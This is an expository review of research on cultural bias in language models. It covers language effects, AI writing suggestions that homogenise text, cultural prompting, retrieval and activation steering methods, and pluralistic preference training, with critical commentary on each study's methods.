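The language of a question seems to affect what a model writes about. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared answers to everyday questions in six languages and found that the language changed the cultural context of the answer. In an earlier study, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, GPT models often answered questions in languages other than English with holidays and songs from English-speaking cultures. The results may differ because newer models have improved, and an instruction to choose a place also encourages a local answer. But when Durmus and colleagues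 asked Anthropic's model for its opinions, changing the language had little effect on its answers. Language may therefore influence the places and customs a model mentions more than the values it expresses.

### Names that pass for cultural understanding

If a model sets a French story in Paris and calls the baker Monsieur Léon, a reader may conclude that it understands France. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this impression depends on names and wording. The study analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, covering 18 occupations. Some were one-word completions of a sentence about, say, a nurse, and the rest were stories and news articles.

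The models' gender stereotyping varied more by task in English than in Chinese. Feng and colleagues scored it as the share of outputs that gave an occupation its stereotypical gender minus the share that gave it the other gender. If 80% of the nurses in the outputs are women and 20% are men, the score is 0.6. In English, the models scored between 0.5 and 0.8 when they completed a sentence, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news articles. In Chinese, scores were similar across the three tasks, mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. A researcher who tested only English sentence completion would have misjudged the stereotyping in both English stories and Chinese news articles.

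Feng and colleagues extracted 4,562 cultural references, such as apple pie, coq au vin and Grandma Li. A model rated how relevant each was to English, French and Chinese settings, and the references scored highest for the language of the text they came from. The researchers then trained a program to predict that language from the original wording, from an English translation, and from a translation with names replaced by a blank.

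| What the program saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| English translation without names | 55.8% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The first drop is unsurprising because anyone can tell Chinese characters from French. The second drop is more informative because it shows how much the names contributed after the wording was removed. A model that changed Ms Brown to Grandma Li but kept the same plot would look culturally aware in many tests.

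But removing names also removes some cultural content. If a story is about a family that travels home for the Mid-Autumn Festival, blanking out the festival's name removes part of what the story is about. The 55.8% may therefore understate how much cultural content there was. It may also overstate how much the models understood, because a stereotyped dish would help the program as much as a well-chosen one.

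These references came from only 3,926 texts, or 6.6% of the stories and articles. Either most of the texts had few details that tied them to a culture, or the extraction missed many references. The researchers didn't measure how many it missed.

### Shame in Indonesian

The opposite problem is that a model gets the words right but interprets the situation in a foreign way. In The Jakarta Post, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions in English and Indonesian. One set of questions was about *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as a more social awareness of one's position among other people. Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because of a relative's behaviour.

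The models included the social side of *malu* when the anthropologist asked for a definition, but all three treated it as a private emotion when a question used the word to describe a situation. One answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Similarly, answers about *pendidikan* (education) focused on personal autonomy and the labour market, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has traditionally stressed.

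The models could define *malu* but didn't apply its meaning, just as they could label gestures but still recommended them in the wrong country. The case also supports the idea that language changes a model's subject matter more than its values. In the 24-language study, questions in Indonesian led to answers about Indonesia 76% of the time.

The evidence, though, is one expert's reading of a small set of answers. The article gives no counts or model versions, and the expert who judged the answers had also proposed the theory. Other Indonesians might have judged them differently, since a student in Jakarta who feels *malu* before a job interview may well want help with her confidence. In a stronger test, several Indonesians would rate the answers without knowing whether a model or an Indonesian counsellor had written them.

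### Writing with a model's suggestions

A writer who accepts a language model's suggestions puts the model's words into her own text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. They could accept a suggestion by pressing one key.

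The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. It could adapt after a writer typed something Indian, but by then she had already written the part that required local knowledge.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts whose author's country a program guessed correctly | 90.6% | 83.5% |
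| The same for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Average time an Indian took per text | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |

Similarity rose by 0.44 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the suggestions had no effect. The email result is more worrying because an email about leave doesn't need to mention food or festivals. A program that always guessed the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what had distinguished the two countries' emails.

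The study's significance test makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is, because it treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although they come from 118 people and each text appears in many pairs. The evidence for changes in what people chose to write about is weaker still. Three Indians who received suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none of those without suggestions did, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

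With suggestions from GPT-4o, Indians seem to have written more like Americans, and both groups seem to have written more like the model. The suggestions moved the Indians' texts towards those of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts towards those of unaided Indians by 0.12. The Indians also took more of their text from the model (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), which could explain part of their larger shift. Agarwal and colleagues reply that trust in AI differs between cultures, so heavier use is part of how the harm occurs. That is fair if the question is what happens to Indian users, but the difference in use makes the result a weaker measure of how Western the model is.

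The texts about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show details that the numbers don't capture. One person who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but much of the rest, about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth, could equally describe Christmas.

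Sarvam-M, a model made in India, did little better than GPT-4o in a later experiment. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Indian participants wrote with one of the two models. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only 0.016 more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o, on the same kind of scale.

### Whether people's values change

A participant who accepts the suggestion "sushi" to finish a two-dollar task sooner hasn't necessarily changed her favourite food, let alone her values. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short values questionnaire after the writing task. They used it to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of ten values. They report no comparison between participants who had received suggestions and those who hadn't.

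Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a values questionnaire after each of three pieces of advice. Some participants talked through the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions did not mention values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

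People who had talked to a model gave more weight than those readers did to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the shift had almost disappeared. The advice people wrote kept words and ideas from their conversations but did not become detectably more alike.

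A temporary shift can still matter if it comes just before a decision. If the pharmacist in Hyderabad talks to a model just before she answers her parents, the shift could affect her answer even if her priorities return to normal later that day. But all the participants were American, so the experiment can't show that she would shift in the same way, or that conversations with models make people elsewhere more Western. The experiment also doesn't measure the full effect of using AI, because the comparison group read AI text too.

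The best evidence of a longer effect comes from an experiment by Teng and others, which Rahman and colleagues cite. In it, five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, but the researchers had told the chatbot to change them, and neutral chats had no effect. A judgement about one case is also narrower than a value, since someone can change her mind about a particular lie while still caring about honesty as much as before.

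None of these experiments shows that ordinary use of a language model lastingly changes people's values, but none was designed to detect a slow change. To look for one, researchers could measure the values of several thousand people in India, give a random half free use of an AI assistant, and ask everyone the same questions a year later. They would have to ask when nobody had just used the assistant, or they might only measure the temporary shift again.

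## Experiments that steer a finished model towards a culture

A company that offers an American model to customers in Jordan usually can't afford to retrain it, but it can change what the model reads before it answers. If it has access to the model's internal numbers, it can also adjust them while the model writes. Both methods are cheap compared with training, and the company can use them for some customers and not others.

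### Cultural prompting

The simplest method is cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a given country or group would. *The American Ghost in the Machine*, for example, used the instruction "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question."

Tao, Viberg and colleagues ran a widely copied early test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions used to make the World Values Survey's map. The researchers used the answers to place each model on the map and measured its distance from 107 countries and territories. They then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, and measured the distance again.

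Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. With the three newest models, naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries and made no difference or made the match worse for the rest.

The effect varied greatly between countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so Finnish users would have got a closer match without naming their country. Some loss was likely for Finland because the model started so close that it had little room to improve. But that doesn't explain why the increase was so large, or why the distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. A company could avoid the worst cases by checking each country against survey data and leaving out the instruction where it makes the match worse.

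*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on models whose weights are public and found that naming a country still helped. It also used a program to search for instructions that bring the models' answers closest to the survey. The program's instructions beat handwritten ones in most settings.

### Eight models, six countries and Hofstede's dimensions

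In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown tested cultural prompting on eight models from five companies. They used a questionnaire that scores a country on six dimensions developed by Hofstede and later collaborators:

- **Power distance:** how far people accept unequal power, for example whether employees are afraid to contradict their boss.
- **Individualism:** how far people put themselves and their close family before a larger group.
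- **Masculinity:** how much weight people give to achievement and competition, as opposed to cooperation and quality of life.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uncomfortable people are with unclear or unpredictable situations.
- **Long-term orientation:** how much people value thrift and persistence, as opposed to tradition and national pride.
- **Indulgence:** how freely people enjoy themselves, as opposed to restraining their desires.

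Each score comes from four questions. For individualism, people rate the importance of personal time, job security, interesting work and a job that family and friends respect, from 1 (utmost) to 5 (little or none). The formula uses a group's average ratings:

individualism = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respect − interesting work) + a constant

A group that cares more about personal time than about security gives personal time the lower number, which raises the group's score. A one-step change in the average rating of one item changes the score by 35 points.

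Researchers dispute these dimensions partly because Hofstede derived the original four from surveys of employees of one company, IBM. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that such a sample can't represent whole nations. National scores also leave out differences within countries. Applying the scores to models adds another problem, because a model's scores can change with the language of the prompt. *Faithful or evasive?* (2026), a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites research that found a marked shift of this kind in one model.

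Each model answered the 24 questions 50 times for each of six countries, and 50 times with no country named. Luther and Brown then added up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's published scores. With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming the country reduced the total gap for seven models, by between 4% (GPT-4.1) and 25% (Mistral Large). Luther and Brown report larger reductions because they divide by the total after prompting. For Llama 3.1, the total rose by 38%. It had started with the lowest total of the eight, so, like GPT-4o with Finland, it had the most room to get worse.

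The table shows the average distance of the eight models from each country.

| Country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 |
| India | 159 | 124 |
| Iran | 141 | 146 |
| Japan | 209 | 169 |
| China | 210 | 173 |
| France | 164 | 186 |

The models came nearly a fifth closer to Japan and China, but both countries remained hard to match, even for models made in China. When instructed to answer as a Chinese person, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 were 189 and 180 points from China. GPT-4, an American model, was only 121 points away with no instruction, although naming China increased the distance to 175. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's values come from its training data and not from its maker's country. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data.

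After prompting, the results were worst for France. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. GPT-5 came closer to China's scores when told that it was Iranian (within 84 points) than when told that it was Chinese (181 points away).

Models playing Japanese people were very strict about company rules and gave little weight to free time, which put their indulgence scores below Japan's measured score. This resembles the familiar picture of the overworked Japanese employee. But the same models scored low on masculinity, on which Japan's measured score is very high.

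These distances are less reliable than they look, because Luther and Brown set the constant in each formula so that the middle of the models' range came out at 50. A model's distance from Japan therefore depends partly on how extreme the other models' answers were, and leaving out one model could change the ranking of countries.

### Looking up people with similar backgrounds

A country's name tells a model little about any one person. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, instead give the model descriptions of what similar people told a survey. Their system works in three steps:

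1. A model reads the answers of about 97,000 people in the World Values Survey. For each person, it writes a paragraph about their values and another about their background, such as age, religion and education.
2. For a new person, the system finds the 100 respondents with the most similar backgrounds, and a second program selects the best three.
3. The model reads the new person's background and the three summaries of values, and then predicts how that person would answer a question.

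The researchers tested ValuesRAG on respondents to six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. A prediction counted as correct if it was in the same half of the scale as the person's real answer. GPT-4o mini was right 49.7% of the time when given no information about the person, 57.6% when given only the person's background, and 62.0% with ValuesRAG. The gain over background alone was largest in India (from 61.6% to 70.0%) and smallest in the United States (from 75.6% to 77.8%). With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average rose from 56.5% to 59.8%.

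In Latin America, GPT-4o mini with ValuesRAG was right only 50.3% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The comparison also leaves out an obvious baseline, predicting each country's most common answer for everyone who lives there. This method needs no language model and might have been as accurate.

The method is useful mainly because it can show a model how people with similar backgrounds disagree. In one example, the model had to predict what a 63-year-old Protestant American man thought about sex before marriage. The system found three white American men in their sixties, one with progressive politics and another with moderate views. A label such as "American Protestant" would have hidden that difference. Adding more summaries did not help, and accuracy fell to 60.7% with ten.

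### Adding comments from smaller models

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) get other perspectives from small models. They further trained six small models, each on writing from one community, using news and social media from the political left, centre and right. The large model that writes the final answer is unchanged.

Each small model first comments on the question. The system then uses the comments differently for each of the three kinds of pluralism:

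- **Overton:** The large model summarises all the comments in one reply.
- **Steerable:** The large model picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for, and bases its reply on that.
- **Distributional:** The large model answers separately after reading each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population.

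Suppose two communities make up 70% and 30% of a population. If the large model assigns "wait" a probability of 80% when given the larger community's comment and 40% when given the smaller community's, the combined probability is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%.

The researchers tested the distributional version on GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' set of international survey questions. ChatGPT's average distance from national opinion was 0.435 when the prompt named only the country. It fell to 0.390 when the prompt also asked for diverse values and perspectives, and to 0.316 with the six small models. The method helped most for the United States and least for Nigeria, probably because the small models had learned mainly from American sources. Adding one model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures reduced the distance from Japan and India by a further 5.2% on average, and adding one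 for African cultures reduced the distance from Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%.

Part of the main gain may come from averaging rather than from the communities. Averaging several sets of probabilities spreads them out, which moves an overconfident model closer to almost any population whose members disagree. When the researchers replaced the six political models with models trained on cultural texts from different continents, ChatGPT's distance from world opinion rose slightly, to 0.322. A mixture of political and cultural models did best, at 0.300. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the large model equally varied comments from no particular community.

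For advice, the summaries matter more than the probabilities. On average, only about half of the small models' comments were reflected at all in the large model's reply, so a community can have its own model and still be left out of the answer.

### Adjusting values inside the model

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, get varied comments without training any small models. They use the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text, called activations. Researchers can show a model pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they favour a value, such as tradition, and find the direction in which the activations differ. Adding some of that direction while the model writes should then make its text favour tradition more:

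new activations = old activations + strength × direction

VISPA uses a list of 31 values, including Schwartz's ten basic values, Hofstede's six dimensions, moral theories such as utilitarianism, ubuntu and Confucianism, and ideas such as honour, karma and face. A separate program scores each value's relevance to the question and keeps the top six. A model then writes six comments, with its activations pushed towards a different value each time, and a main model combines them much as in *Modular Pluralism*. Researchers must be able to change the activations of the model that writes the comments, but the main model can be a closed one such as ChatGPT.

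The main test used health scenarios, each with a list of values that a good reply should reflect. With ChatGPT as the main model, replies reflected 26.7% of these values under plain prompting and 34.9% with VISPA. With both of the Qwen 2.5 models tested, asking a model to play several characters did better than VISPA (44.3% compared with 36.5%, and 42.7% compared with 37.9%). On general questions, with Llama 2 as the main model, VISPA and role-playing followed a requested perspective about equally well (37.3% and 37.7%), but VISPA came closer to how often people give each answer (a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.38 for role-playing).

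Averaged over six main models, plain prompting covered 26.9% of the values in the health scenarios, VISPA covered 36.7%, and using six values picked at random covered 34.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining several different comments rather than from choosing relevant values.

VISPA also chooses values to suit the question, not the person asking. The pharmacist in Hyderabad and a pharmacist in Stockholm would get comments based on the same six values if they described the same quarrel. The direction for "Confucianism" comes from example texts in English, so it may not match what people in Seoul or Taipei would recognise as Confucianism. The method is better suited to widening the range of views in a reply than to answering as people in one place would.

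### Flattening and caricature

A model that knows only a person's country may give everyone from that country the same answer. Luther and Brown's scores show signs of this. The average of 50 answers to a question should usually fall between whole numbers, but 38 of Llama 3.1's 42 scores are exactly what the formulas give for whole-number averages. The simplest explanation is that its 50 simulated people usually all chose the same option, even though the researchers had set the model to be as random as possible.

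ValuesRAG has a similar risk, because two people with the same background get the same three summaries. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that the problem is general, with answers becoming less diverse and moving towards the majority's preferences as models came closer to a culture's values.

A model can also exaggerate the differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. For each question, they average the countries' answers and calculate how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used). They do the same for the model's simulated countries and divide the model's result by the human one. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. They call a score below 100% flattening and a score above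 100% caricature.

In this invented example, people in two countries answer a yes-or-no question, and three models simulate them.

| | "Yes" in country A | "Yes" in country B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Model with half the real gap | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Model with twice the real gap | 70% | 30% | 415% |
| Model that always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | about 4,300% |

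The score grows roughly with the square of the gap, so 400% means the countries are about twice as far apart as they should be, not four times. The last row shows that the two failures can be connected, because a model that gives everyone in a country the same answer can make the countries look far more different than they are.

Chae and colleagues simulated 300 people per country with each of four models and three kinds of prompt. They used six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and 50 questions from a personality test for three countries.

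| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| Country and a short character sketch, expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Country and a detailed list of traits, beliefs and habits | 14–59% |

Naming only the country always produced caricature, with gaps between countries roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size, while detailed profiles always produced flattening. The researchers may have partly caused the flattening, because they drew the traits from the same list for every country, which made a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German equally likely to have any given belief.

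The detailed profiles nevertheless came closest to the real answers on most of the usual measures. This is possible because the differences between national averages are small compared with models' errors. Replacing every country's real World Values Survey answers with the overall average would produce an error only 9.3% as large as a typical model's. A researcher who looked only at similarity scores could therefore choose a method that removes most of the differences between countries.

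The new measure records the size of the differences but not their direction, so a model that swapped the Indians' and Australians' answers would still score 100%. The models were also fairly small, and all the prompts were in English. It is best to use the measure alongside similarity scores, as Chae and colleagues recommend.

Other researchers use "flattening" to mean showing a narrow picture of one culture. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) defines stereotyping as the kind of flattening that relies on stock features. An image generator that always drew Indian weddings in the same hotel ballroom would flatten them in this sense without using the usual stereotypes.

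### Who decides which culture a user belongs to

Every method that steers a model towards a country or group needs a way to identify which one. The user can state it, the company can take it from an account or an internet address, or the model can guess it from a name or a language. Users know their own background best, but many won't think to mention it, and some would rather not.

The table uses Luther and Brown's figures to estimate the loss from a wrong guess. It averages results across their eight models and assumes each user is typical of his or her country.

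| User | No country named | Right country | Wrong country | How often a guess must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, mistaken for Japanese | 128 | 112 | 224 | 85% |
| Japanese, mistaken for American | 209 | 169 | 238 | 42% |

For the American user, a right guess brings the model 17 points closer and a wrong one pushes it 95 points away, so guessing helps only if it is right at least 85% of the time. For the Japanese user, a right guess helps more and a wrong one does less harm, because the models' default answers are already far from Japan. These figures are only as reliable as the distances used to calculate them, but they suggest that a system should need more evidence before it moves away from a default that already suits the user.

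The language of a prompt can change a model's answer even when nobody tells the model to take it into account. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (2026) found that models rated the same case of depression as more severe, and were more likely to suggest a therapist, when the case was written in English than in Chinese. The result doesn't show which advice is better, but a student from Chengdu who writes in English because she lives in Manchester would have no way of knowing that her choice of language had affected the advice.

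Guessing a user's culture from where they live can also lead to mistakes. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates cultural insensitivity with an assistant that upsets a user from Varanasi, a city sacred to Hindus, by recommending beef. But Varanasi also has many Muslims, and a system that treated everyone there as a devout Hindu would be wrong about them. Avoiding beef does little harm, because a Muslim who gets a lentil recipe can ask for another. Assuming that a woman in Varanasi wants her father's approval before taking a job would be more serious.

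Wu and Bodhwani think labels such as nationality are useful for checking a model against a defined population, but not for assuming what any individual member believes. When giving personal advice, a system can often avoid such labels by asking users what they care about. If a company does set a country or religion in advance, it could show users the setting and let them change or remove it.

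## Training on values and preferences collected in many countries

A company can tell a trained model which country to answer for, but the answers then depend on what the model already associates with that country. With more money, the company can train the model on judgements collected from people who live there, but it has to decide what the model should learn when those people disagree.

### What people want from machines

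In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and others published in 2018, visitors to a website chose who should die in scenarios where a self-driving car's brakes had failed. For example, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger, a child. Across millions of choices, people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

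The researchers grouped countries with similar choices into three clusters. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one was largely Latin American. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

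These choices are a poor guide to policy or to what any country wants its cars to do, though the clusters are better evidence that moral intuitions vary. The participants were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so a country's results don't represent its population. The scenarios also assume that a car can predict exactly who will die, which a real car almost never can. The website didn't let participants refuse the comparison. When the psychologists Bigman and Gray later let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, people tended to choose that over sparing someone because of age or sex.

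Ge and others (2024) asked Chinese, European American and African American participants what they wanted from AI in everyday life. Compared with European Americans, Chinese participants cared less about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it, while African Americans' answers had something in common with both groups. These findings are compatible with Gabriel's view that people would probably value human control over AI. Someone may want a warm relationship with an assistant at home and still want engineers to be able to switch it off.

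### Choosing between answers

To train a language model, developers need people's judgements of particular answers. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and others published in 2024, contains conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants often discussed values or controversial topics, and they judged the models' answers. The median participant held six conversations. More than 40% of the participants lived in the United States or Britain, more than 65% were white, and 99% of the comparisons were in English. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagreed or asked about different things.

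People can also only show a preference for an answer they are offered. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one. If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, a set of four independent replies will include at least one only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). In the other 85% of cases, a devout rater and an atheist both choose among secular replies. They may pick the same one because it is the best written, and they will then appear to agree in the data.

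In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how common this problem is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, each with four answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. Most requests concerned the two dimensions of the World Values Survey's map. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0.

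People's average scores centred on the balanced answer, but every country had many people in each corner of the map. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models in English, and nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models' tendency towards secular and self-expressive answers was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

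The study probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the questions were evenly split, each person answered only about seven on each dimension. If people chose at random among the three written answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so scores would vary even if everyone had the same preferences. The models' scores were steadier because each model answered every question. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are. Neither problem explains why all the models lean the same way.

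Asking one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values" added variety. With its earlier answers in context, the model could follow a secular answer with a different kind. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. When the answers were generated independently, a set of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. With the new instruction, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Making a model's output more random did not reliably add variety, because different words can express the same values.

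To test whether this would improve training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on its choices. When the answers came from independent sampling, the trained models expressed the value more than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even of PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models. When one model had deliberately varied its answers, the trained models expressed the value more than the originals about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that varied answers can teach a model a value, but because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, it doesn't show that people who hold the value would recognise it in the model's answers.

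Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Participants chose among four answers to each prompt. Some prompts were set in advance, and participants wrote the others. In the first round of each conversation, three of the answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and participants explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question.

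The range of answers still depends on how a model represents "diverse values". If the model can only produce a caricature of a tradition, raters from that tradition will have to choose between the caricature and somebody else's view. Asking some of them to write their own answers would help identify what the model's answers leave out.

### The reasons behind a choice

A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate or clear, even if she dislikes its values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons in raters' written comments on PRISM conversations about values and controversial topics, where values should matter most. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy.

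People mentioned values in only 10.4% of cases even among the quarter of pairs whose answers differed most in values. Values probably affect more choices than that, because people don't always recognise or state their reasons. A woman who calls advice to confront her father "unhelpful" may mean that a good daughter would never do it. Still, a developer who trains a model on such choices will mostly teach it to be clear and useful, even if the raters come from 75 countries.

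Yao and colleagues asked people for their values directly. Their dataset, Re³Culture, contains responses from more than 700 people, with over 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked a realistic situation, ranked the values that mattered in it, and wrote the answer they thought best. They did this once based on their own views and once based on what they believed their community expected.

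The rankings can reveal differences that the answers don't. One participant from Singapore and one from China both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant wanted to prevent social harm and keep public order. They might well disagree about a true report that could cause a panic.

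### When the larger group wins

Even if every rater judges answers purely by their values, a single score based on everyone's choices favours the larger group, as in the example of declining a dinner invitation. The size of this advantage depends on the training. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer the secular reply for the grieving user and 20 prefer the religious one. Ordinary preference training then scores the secular reply higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

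A setting called β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, then after ideal training the ratio of secular to religious replies is:

(80/20)^(1/β)

| β | Ratio of secular to religious replies | Share of secular replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | nearly 100% |

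At β = 1, the model gives each reply as often as the raters chose it, as distributional pluralism requires. Developers often use values around 0.1 because they want large improvements in accuracy and helpfulness. At that setting, the model almost never gives the religious reply, although a fifth of the raters preferred it.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, changes what the training tries to maximise. It sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a separate scoring system for each group. It then looks at the lowest score instead of the average, a choice that also arose over the replies to the pharmacist:

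- **Pooled training** maximises 0.8 × the majority's score + 0.2 × the minority's score.
- **MaxMin-RLHF** maximises the lower of the two scores.

Suppose each group scores its preferred reply 1 and the other group's reply 0. Both give 0.7 to a third reply, which offers comfort and asks whether the user's faith helps her.

| Reply | Majority's score | Minority's score | Pooled score | Lower score |
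|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Religious | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Asks about faith | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Pooled training selects the secular reply, and MaxMin-RLHF selects the reply that asks a question. Without that third reply, MaxMin-RLHF would give the secular reply half the time and the religious reply the other half. Each group's score would then be 0.5, and the pooled score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Varied candidate answers therefore matter here too, because they are more likely to include a compromise.

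Group size doesn't affect this objective, so the results would be the same if only two raters in 100 preferred the religious reply. This protects a small religious minority, but it would equally protect a small group of raters who wanted the model to insult their neighbours. The developer has to decide which groups qualify for protection, because a method that finds groups from raters' choices can't determine this.

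A less drastic way to protect minorities is to keep their ratings in the data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated a model's answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

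| Ratings used for training | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves just one rating per answer. A simple explanation is that an average preserves how strongly people felt. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, a majority vote records it as harmless and discards the third rating. Having more training data may also explain part of the advantage, especially over using only the unanimous ratings, which covered a small share of the answers.

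### Turning survey answers into training examples

Recruiting thousands of raters in dozens of countries is expensive, while the World Values Survey already has answers from most of the world. CultureLLM, a 2024 project, used a program to reword questions from the survey into a larger set of examples. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that the project's developers then trained a separate adapter for each culture, which is a small set of added numbers that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original model intact. The trained models did better at tasks outside the survey, such as detecting offensive language. Detecting offensive language takes some knowledge of what people find insulting, but success at it doesn't show how a model would advise them.

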